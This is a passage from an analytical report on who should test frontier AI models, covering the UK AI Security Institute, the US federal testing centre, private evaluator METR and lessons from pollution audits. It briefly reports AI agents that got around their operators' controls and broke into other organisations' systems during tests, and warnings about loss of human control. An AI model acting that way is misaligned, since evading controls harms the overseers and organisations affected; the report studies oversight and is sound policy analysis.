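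The studies showed no apparent difference in how they reported harms. That is mildly reassuring for AI, where most safety tests look for harms, but a developer wants its model to look safe much as a drug company wants its product to look effective.

### What carries over to AI

These studies are mainly relevant to testing and, in the case of the drug studies, to research. They don't help decide who should investigate incidents, advise agencies or train staff.

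The Gujarat audits show that the terms on which examiners work can matter a great deal. The auditors were all private firms, and the same firms reported differently under different rules. So a government could probably make private AI testing more honest without employing the testers, by choosing them itself, paying them properly and having someone else check a sample of their work. None of the studies shows whether public testers would do better than private ones on equally good terms.

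The audits also had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down, and pollution fell at the plants with the most reason to expect closure. The British and American government institutes have no such power. Making reports about AI models more truthful might therefore change developers' behaviour much less, unless customers or other agencies act on the reports.

The Gujarat market had hundreds of plants and, depending on the year, 34 to 42 audit firms, so an auditor who annoyed one plant could find work at others. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so even an evaluator assigned by lottery would soon be assigned to the same company again. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit complex audits such as those of company accounts, but Mählmann's results are a reason for caution about long relationships.

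Pollution is also easier to measure than safety. The limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and any reading could be checked against it. AI has no agreed number at which a model counts as safe, and two honest teams can reach different results because one tried harder or knew better ways to draw out what the model can do. This would make an accuracy bonus hard to calculate. If the bonus depended on agreement with a second team, evaluators might all settle on the same easy test.

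Re-checking was easy in Gujarat because a technician could return to the same chimney a few days later and use the same standard method. A serious re-check of an AI model requires a second skilled team with the same access to the same version, and usually the developer's permission. Fixed benchmarks are an exception, since anyone with access can run the questions again. The Gujarat design therefore suits routine AI testing much better than open-ended probing for dangerous abilities.

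Finally, Gujarat's plants faced closure if they failed to submit an audit. Even so, only about 70% of the plants under the new rules submitted one each year, though some of the others claimed that the requirement didn't apply to them. Outside testing of AI developers is mostly voluntary, so a company that was randomly assigned a strict evaluator could decline. A government would probably have to make testing compulsory before it could assign evaluators at random.

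## The record of the UK AI Security Institute

AISI is the best-funded government body that tests advanced AI models, so its record is the strongest case for building national AI safety capacity inside the state. It has hired scientists who could earn more at a company, tested more than 30 models and advised a prime minister. But in September 2026 it lacked access to several new American models, and British ministers could do little except negotiate.

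### How the government set it up

In 2023 ministers created the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team meant to give the government its own experts on advanced AI. That October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) predicted that in the first half of 2024 a handful of companies would finish training models that could go well beyond the best existing ones. It warned that models with expert programming skills could increase the threat of cyber attacks. A few days later the government turned the taskforce into AISI. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that people's ability to build powerful systems had exceeded their ability to make them safe, and that the first step was to understand what the systems could do.

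The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a separate agency. Many of its leaders have backgrounds outside government. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor and entrepreneur, and the director, Henry de Zoete, was an investor before he became the prime minister's AI adviser. One research director came from Google DeepMind, another runs a laboratory at Oxford, and the vice-chair once led OpenAI's governance team. AISI says that it has more than 100 technical staff and that its founders designed it "like a startup in the government".

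Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI pays less than companies do but has still drawn leading technical people into government. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls asking beforehand what he would work on if others were already covering evaluations. Someone asked for his own ideas, and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. He now spends most of his time on safety cases for loss of control. He also says that safety work at a company had made him uneasy because it speeds up AI as well as making it safer.

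This fits Aghion and colleagues' argument that scientists will give up some pay for the freedom to choose their work. But Irving was writing to attract recruits, and a junior tester probably has less choice than a chief scientist. Some leaders also haven't stayed long. Adam Beaumont (2025), then director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that he had joined only a few months earlier, and by September 2026 de Zoete was director.

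### The money

AISI received £240 million in the multi-year Spending Review of June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Mint reports the same figure alongside an annual budget of about £66 million, which AISI's website confirms. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, so the two figures probably describe much the same money.

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new systems, research and technical standards, but doesn't say how many years the funding covers. If it covers three years, AISI's annual budget would rise from about £66 million to about £106 million. The equivalent American centre gets about $10 million a year.

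News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a third total for the government's backing of AISI, £360 million. That happens to equal £240 million plus £120 million, but the article appeared in May, five months before the government announced the extra money.

The October package also paid for work that AISI doesn't do. The main items related to safety and security were:

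| Recipient | New money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Using AI to detect biological threats |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m | Preparing for priority pathogens |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents in cyber defence |
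| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigating and responding to incidents |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m over three years | Studying AI's effects on jobs and growth |

AISI gets about a quarter of this money. The government could have given it the new jobs in biology and incident investigation, but created other bodies for them.

### What the tests have found

In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from the first two years of this work. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond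 them. The length of some cyber tasks that the systems could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months.

A ministry can plan around a trend like that more easily than around one model's score. To measure it, testers need access to models from several companies over several years, which a developer testing its own products doesn't have. Outside evaluators such as METR also track trends across companies, so a tester doesn't have to be a government body to do this kind of study. Government status may have helped more in spring 2026, when AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and News Times reports that security experts cited them widely.

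AISI's hardest cyber test so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company that holds sensitive commercial research. Staff spent five months designing, building and securing it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the test. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help. AISI said the test was completed the first time its staff used it.

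The simulated company had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary user could break into a well-defended company with the public version. But AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, because the models had done original security research, which its testers hadn't seen before. It also said there was no evidence that the rapid progress since April 2026 would slow, so the eight-month doubling time may already be out of date.

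Zero Energy also shows why testing needs a permanent team. Once the best models can all pass a test, it no longer shows which is better, and someone has to build a harder one. That is difficult to arrange through a contract for a fixed set of tests.

Computing power is another cost. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate cyber risks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It advised readers to interpret every result together with the computing budget behind it. A private contractor could cut costs by using less computing power in its tests. AISI has less reason to economise because it has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

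Some of AISI's useful results require no special access, so no developer or foreign government can easily stop the research. For example, AISI compared the cyber skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare after a closed model gains a dangerous ability, before people can get a similar ability without any company monitoring how they use it.

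### Software, research and grants

Inspect, AISI's software for testing AI models, may have spread further than any of the institute's findings. AISI gives it away, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States. They think it could become the standard tool for companies as well, which would save new testing firms the cost of building their own. Inspect is therefore close to a public good, but an error in it could affect results in many countries at once.

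AISI's scientists also publish in academic journals, including large-scale experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. Publication lets outside experts judge the methods, which matters because much of AISI's other work is secret. AISI says in its research agenda that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is too sensitive.

The institute also pays outsiders to do research. Its grants for alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, total about £27 million for some 60 projects. For an earlier fund, opened in March 2025, DSIT (2025) invited applications from researchers and non-profits anywhere in the world and gave priority to ideas that would not go ahead without the money. So even the leading example of public provision buys some of its basic research from private bodies, which fits Besley and Ghatak's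 case for publicly funding independent non-profits.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI shouldn't become a research funder, because it needs its technical staff for work that only it can do. Their concern is reasonable if scientists spend months reading applications. But AISI's scientists probably know better than a general funding agency which problems testers can't yet solve, and a small grants team could use that knowledge without taking many people off testing.

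### What reached policy

AISI's most direct influence is on developers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer in March 2026 that AISI's tests had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He has also said that AISI works with developers to fix such weaknesses before the systems are widely used. This is a benefit of testing before release, but the number of vulnerabilities means little unless we know how serious they were and how many the developers fixed.

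AISI's influence is harder to trace in the measures that Narayan announced on 12 October 2026. The government would extend two pilots that had used frontier AI to find more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its own systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It would also consider changing a cyber security bill so that organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI's part was to help work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents.

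Other bodies had done much of the groundwork. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran internal events in which staff used frontier AI to find over 400 software flaws. The summer's break-ins by AI agents were probably a stronger reason to act than any AISI report. AISI's earlier tests may have helped ministers understand those incidents faster, but the announcement gives no evidence of this.

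On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham quoted that conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He then set out four principles for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, including independent verification of whether developers are managing risks effectively (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). A private group could have written a similar letter, but would have had more trouble getting a prime minister to present its conclusion to Parliament within a day.

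According to Inc. Russia, the letter cited evidence that Anthropic's models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also cited evidence that each OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI acknowledged that many of these figures were the developers' own estimates and listed reasons why progress might slow, such as shortages of computing power and new training data.

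The letter also points to a gap in pre-deployment testing. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. An institute that sees a model shortly before its release can therefore be far behind what the company is already using. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research and managing risk. Because the standards are voluntary, AISI would still depend on developers to show it what they are doing internally.

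DSIT's measures don't measure how useful AISI's advice is. The overview in its annual report puts AISI under "technology you can trust", where the only key indicator is the share of adults who report potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share could stay the same however good or bad AISI's work was.

### Who can withhold a model

AISI's voluntary access to models proved fragile in 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. Later that month, the White House asked that new models be withheld from AISI.

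Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* treats the Mythos 5.1 decision as a sign that Anthropic was following the White House's request. It is unclear whether the company or the US government made the decision, but AISI could not have overruled either of them.

The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee raised the matter with AISI. De Zoete replied in a letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships with developers let it test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". His reply is a fair answer to the charge that AISI had lost all its access, but it is less reassuring about risks specific to one company's model, since testing OpenAI's safeguards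 reveals little about Anthropic's.

Britain regained access in October through diplomacy. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan lobbied for the change and said a summit between King Charles and technology executives had helped. A non-profit probably could not have enlisted the king's help. But the dispute began between governments, and AISI's position inside the British state may have made it more vulnerable to losing access, because American officials wanted to secure their own systems before sharing models with foreign partners. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

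### Developers' money

AISI's core budget comes from taxpayers, so no developer can end it by cancelling a contract. However, OpenAI and Microsoft help to fund its alignment grants, which support research that may later show whether their products are safe. The risk of company influence is probably smaller if AISI alone chooses the projects and the researchers can publish freely.

The AI Biosecurity Lab gets a much larger share of its support from companies. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Together these contributions could be worth twice the government's £100 million, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. The lab will use AI to detect disease threats and help develop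 vaccines, so it won't be judging its donors' models as AISI does.

Still, ministers who need these companies for a prominent new laboratory have something to lose if AISI publishes a damaging result, as did the minister in the earlier silent evaluator example, who had announced a developer's investment. DSIT also has several goals. Its February 2025 announcement renaming AISI included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

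People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and praised the Biosecurity Lab on its behalf, as Reid reported in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* (2026). AISI needs former company scientists because few other people have worked on frontier models. Rules about financial interests and later jobs could reduce the resulting conflicts of interest without excluding those scientists.

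None of this shows that AISI has softened a finding. It published the Zero Energy result while OpenAI was helping to fund its grants. That is weak evidence of independence, since a company may be happy for people to know how capable its models are. A report that one company's safeguards had failed shortly before a major release would be a better test. AISI came a little closer to that in its letter to Burnham, which said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

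The government has chosen to make the Biosecurity Lab an independent non-profit with public and philanthropic funding, whereas AISI sits inside a ministry. Reid sees a wider strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing departments. Ministers apparently don't think AISI's model suits every job.

### From safety to security

The government's 2023 plan for the institute covered a wide range of harms, including cyber attacks, chemical weapons, chatbots that encourage harmful actions or give biased advice, false content that damages public trust, and humans losing control of advanced systems. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* put national security and crime at the centre of the institute's work and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with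 the Home Office.

After the name change, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves and that the government could not ignore them. His letter addressed a concern that critics could easily take from the new name, that AISI would study only what criminals and hostile states do with AI. AISI's later work supports him, since it covers both misbehaving systems and how AI might manipulate people. The warning that Burnham read out in November was about loss of control rather than crime.

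The examples on AISI's current list of research areas don't include biased advice. Kyle's assurance about dangerous models doesn't address the Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier complaint about testing models in isolation. AISI's specialisation would not be a problem if another public body studied how AI works in public services. But if a minister assumes that AISI covers every kind of AI harm, there could be nobody responsible for a benefits system that treats some claimants unfairly.

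### Whether legal powers would help

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the October measures for placing no obligation on AI developers. According to ITPro, Narayan had promised in the same speech to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. This doesn't really meet her objection, because he gave no date for a law that would make companies comply.

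ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator under DSIT, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. A legal right to test models would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill, but it would also bring back the trust problem that the Centre for Future Generations raised. Parliament could partly avoid this problem by giving a separate regulator the power to demand access to models, which would then ask AISI to test them.

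Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI instead rely less on early access. It would help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, advise on what public buyers should require from them, and develop ways to verify what AI companies and agents are doing. This would require a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. The work would still be useful if the US government cut off access again, but ministers wouldn't learn from it what the newest models can do.

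A British law couldn't fully replace American cooperation. Parliament could forbid companies from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it. But if the American government told a US developer not to give AISI the model, the developer would probably obey and delay its British release. The law would keep the model off the British market until it was tested, but AISI would still know nothing about a system that people were using abroad, including people who might use it to attack Britain.

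## The record of the US federal testing centre

The US federal testing centre does much the same work as AISI, with far less money, in the country where most frontier developers are based. Congress has never written the centre's duties into law. In 2026 the White House forced out one director, another resigned after three months, and officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. This record is evidence against the view that government status protects an evaluator from outside pressure.

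### A start without Congress

In 2023 the Biden White House got the heads of leading developers to agree that the government could test their newest models before release. That autumn, at the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would run the tests.

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, describes its early days in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). The staff was always very small, and he thinks he was about the fifth recruit. Congress neither authorised nor funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what he calls "couch change" from its existing budget.

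Reich cost the government nothing. American law lets outside bodies, often universities or foundations, pay people to work as full-time federal employees, and Stanford lent him to the institute during his sabbatical. Such loans provide expertise cheaply, but only temporarily. Reich seriously considered staying but left after nine months, partly because he had other projects to finish and partly because the institute's future looked uncertain. It also matters who pays, because a foundation with its own views on AI policy might care a good deal about what the institute studied, whereas Stanford had little to gain from any particular test result.

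The institute had three lines of work. It tried to make testing more scientific, since Reich thought each company was making up its own methods and calling them "red teaming" (having people try to make a model misbehave). It designed and ran the tests that companies had agreed to. It also tried to spread good practice, partly by launching an international network of institutes, with ten initial members, in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's list of the institute's output also includes draft guidance for developers and joint pre-deployment tests with the institute's British counterpart.

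Reich thought companies cooperated because it suited them. They could claim that they weren't grading their own homework, and the tests might help protect them from liability if something went badly wrong. The staff tested for only a few specific dangers and worried that someone would mistake a narrow test for a stamp of approval, so they kept repeating that they were not a "safety certification agency". As far as Reich knew, no company had left the arrangement by the time he did. That is a decent result for a body without legal powers, but it is little evidence of what a company would do if a test threatened an important release.

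### Two new names

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to a NIST presentation (2025), the centre would stay inside NIST and become "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported that the centre's tasks included developing guidelines on the security of AI systems, helping industry write voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name.

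He was right about the testing, which continued. But the priorities moved. In March 2026 the centre's chief of staff gave its focus areas in a presentation by NIST (2026):

- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy
- shaping international conditions to favour American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

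The slide isn't a full list of the centre's duties, which still officially include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But a body that both promotes American AI and tests it for dangers has a reason to hope the tests go well. AISI has a milder form of this problem, because its parent ministry also wants AI to help the economy grow.

The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed CAISI to CAISSI. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting, it followed an executive order directing federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The opening description of the centre's role on NIST's website is the same as in 2025 except that "SI" has replaced "AI", so the change seems to have been mostly in vocabulary.

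### What the centre has produced

Congress now allocates the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of AISI, the British institute, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counts about $15 million for the centre in 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, paid over two years. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

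With this money, the centre has maintained its Biden-era testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It has also signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined.

Many of the centre's published evaluations concern Chinese models. CAISI (2025) examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in the month of its release and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but behind the leading American ones. The centre also published reports on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. These evaluations are useful to companies deciding which model to buy. They are also politically easy to publish, since few people in Washington object to unfavourable findings about Chinese products.

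The most informative assessment was a joint one, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It was published on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the company planned to let anyone download it. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The two institutes called the results preliminary because the simulation had no human defenders and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark. An open model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so a testing body can't do much more than give officials an independent estimate of the danger beforehand, and this assessment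 did that before the planned release date.

The centre has had less visible effect on American models. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because CAISI may have shared its findings privately or classified them.

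### A benchmark built with a company

The centre developed its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, with Scale AI, a small example of a public body using a contractor to do more than it could alone. FedScoop reports that the partnership, announced in February 2025, is a cooperative research agreement between the government and the company. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

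DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used to help or harm people. Experts compiled them, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on the set. Models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

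These results cover what information models can provide and when they refuse requests. Showing that a novice with a chatbot could make a chemical weapon would require a different kind of study.

The project's division of work looks sensible, and it fits the earlier case, based on Hart and colleagues' model, for leaving fixed benchmarks to private suppliers. The government chose the subject, and Scale's research lead worked alongside the centre's staff, so the government had people who could judge what it was getting. Scale also kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

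But the first benchmark took about 20 months from the announcement of the partnership, a long time in this field, and the published results are Scale's own. The company would like more of this work. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that it could "easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects, and that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. A centre with $10 million a year could easily end up with more benchmarks than its staff can interpret.

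### Guidance after the break-ins

In October 2026, a few months after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on such incidents. According to ExecutiveGov, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* sets out ten voluntary practices for cases where an agent gets around its operators' controls without being instructed to. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, developers should notify the government, and should confirm that an incident is contained before agents resume work.

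The guidance builds on a workshop in May and on the centre's experience running secure tests of frontier models. A technical body inside the state can produce this sort of practical advice with security agencies, and it came out fairly quickly. However, the guidance is voluntary for developers and doesn't give the centre an investigative role. There is also no standard way yet to test how safely agents behave. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent had booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

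### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and left four days later. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His departure is not in dispute, but the account of the motive comes from unnamed people.

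Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, which could have been a legitimate reason to hesitate over him. But a government that rules out candidates because it is in a dispute with their former employer will soon run short of people who have worked on frontier models.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, first says that Fall resigned but later lists him among those whom the White House "abruptly ousted". Khanna relies on press reports, so his letter doesn't settle why Fall left. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent leader in early November.

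### The halt to public reports

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to Senator Ted Budd's (2026) summary, the order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI was already testing models for cyber risks, and some officials thought the order gave CAISI's job to a new group.

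A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. The centre continued to test models internally. The same people said the White House had made the centre take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer also reports the removal but attributes it to the Commerce Department, which gave no explanation.

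Nobody in the administration has publicly explained the halt. The White House's reply to the Journal praised Cairncross and spoke of a "whole-of-government effort".

Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, wrote on 26 June, although the Associated Press dates the first questions from Congress to August. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had used its reports to warn companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Khanna wrote on 13 August to complain that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had directed the centre in the AI Action Plan to study them and publish "as appropriate". Both letters cite press reports, including the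 Journal's, so they don't independently confirm the order to stop.

The halt was also less complete than some accounts suggest. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out six weeks after the Journal's story, and the incident guidance followed in October, yet the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The Kimi K3 report covers only cyber abilities, which fits Khanna's complaint. The centre does seem to have stopped regularly publishing its own model assessments. Kimi K3 may have been an exception because the model was Chinese, or because AISI could have published its share of the work anyway.

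### Tests that officials could ignore

The centre's work had little apparent influence on the biggest American decisions about AI models that summer. The administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the outcome depended much more on a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, formally made the decision and had the centre's evidence, but was not obliged to use it.

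On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that customers who feared sudden restrictions on American models might switch to Chinese ones. They also wanted Congress to put the process into law.

The administration's June order asked for a voluntary framework under which companies would submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August. But the administration didn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

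The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to hand over key documents, in a letter seen by The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

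There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, as Scale did with DualChem, but the case for keeping the whole framework secret is weaker. A company can't plan a release around rules it hasn't seen, and outside researchers can't point out dangers the tests miss without knowing what the tests cover. A public description of who tests what, and when, would reveal very little to an attacker.

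### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been "asked to informally report to an office of the White House". Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the conversations and wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The AP didn't identify the office or say how often staff would report. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads.

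Critics fear the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks Clayton's appointment is part of a wider effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

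The hopeful view has some merit. In the dispute over Anthropic's models, the centre had technical knowledge but no say, and a direct channel to the White House might have helped. But the channel is informal, so officials can stop using it whenever the advice is unwelcome. Both sides could also be right, if the centre gained influence inside the government but told the public less.

The events of 2026 support the fear about secrecy more than the fear about industry. Security officials reportedly stopped the reports, while OpenAI lobbied for a stronger centre with more resources. OpenAI's support also serves its own interests. A developer would probably prefer to be tested by a civilian body under voluntary agreements, because security officials might judge a model too risky and delay its release. A civilian body also provides the official reassurance that Reich described.

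The centre's purpose is getting harder to explain because the administration is encouraging companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are promoting private evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also build their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators.

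### Which faults come with government

Some of these failures would be unlikely in a private body. The National Cyber Director can't order a non-profit to stop publishing its own research or dismiss its director because of a previous job. But this doesn't mean that every failure of the centre counts against public provision.

Like the US centre, Britain's AISI is part of a ministry and has no power to compel developers, yet its budget is several times larger because British ministers wanted a strong institute. Government institutes can therefore be well funded without a statute, though a statute gives some protection if a later government loses interest.

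The centre also lacked influence when officials were deciding about Mythos and Fable, but a private evaluator would have had no better claim to be heard. A law could require officials to consult the centre and respond to its findings, though they could still overrule it.

The centre also kept its expertise while part of the government. In March 2025 Reich said that, as far as he knew, most of the people hired under Biden were still there after the change of administration. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined the centre on the same day as Reich, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026. The centre has lost staff since it began, but it kept testing through a change of president, two renamings and the loss of two directors. Its weak point was its leadership, and a fixed term for the director would have helped Burns more than any budget increase.

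Secrecy is the fault most characteristic of government, but American agencies can still publish unwelcome facts about powerful companies. The Associated Press points out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. That agency works under a statute, and a similar law could require the AI centre to publish its results. But a detailed account of a model's cyber abilities, unlike crash-test data, might help an attacker. Any duty to publish would therefore need an exception for classified findings, and officials who wanted to suppress a report could try to classify it. Congress could make that harder by requiring an unclassified summary of every assessment and having someone outside the White House check what the government had left out.

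## The record of private evaluators

Private evaluators are not subject to the political control that troubled the US federal centre, but they have to raise their own money and usually need a developer's permission to examine anything important. METR, an American non-profit, has the longest record of working under these conditions.

Beth Barnes founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing tests of AI models, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR's early work with developers was informal. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had helped pilot some testing procedures but had no formal arrangements that guaranteed access.

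METR still needs developers' cooperation for most of its work. Its *Featured Research* lists 15 evaluations of particular models since March 2023, and 12 of them were done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download.

### Measuring progress in human hours

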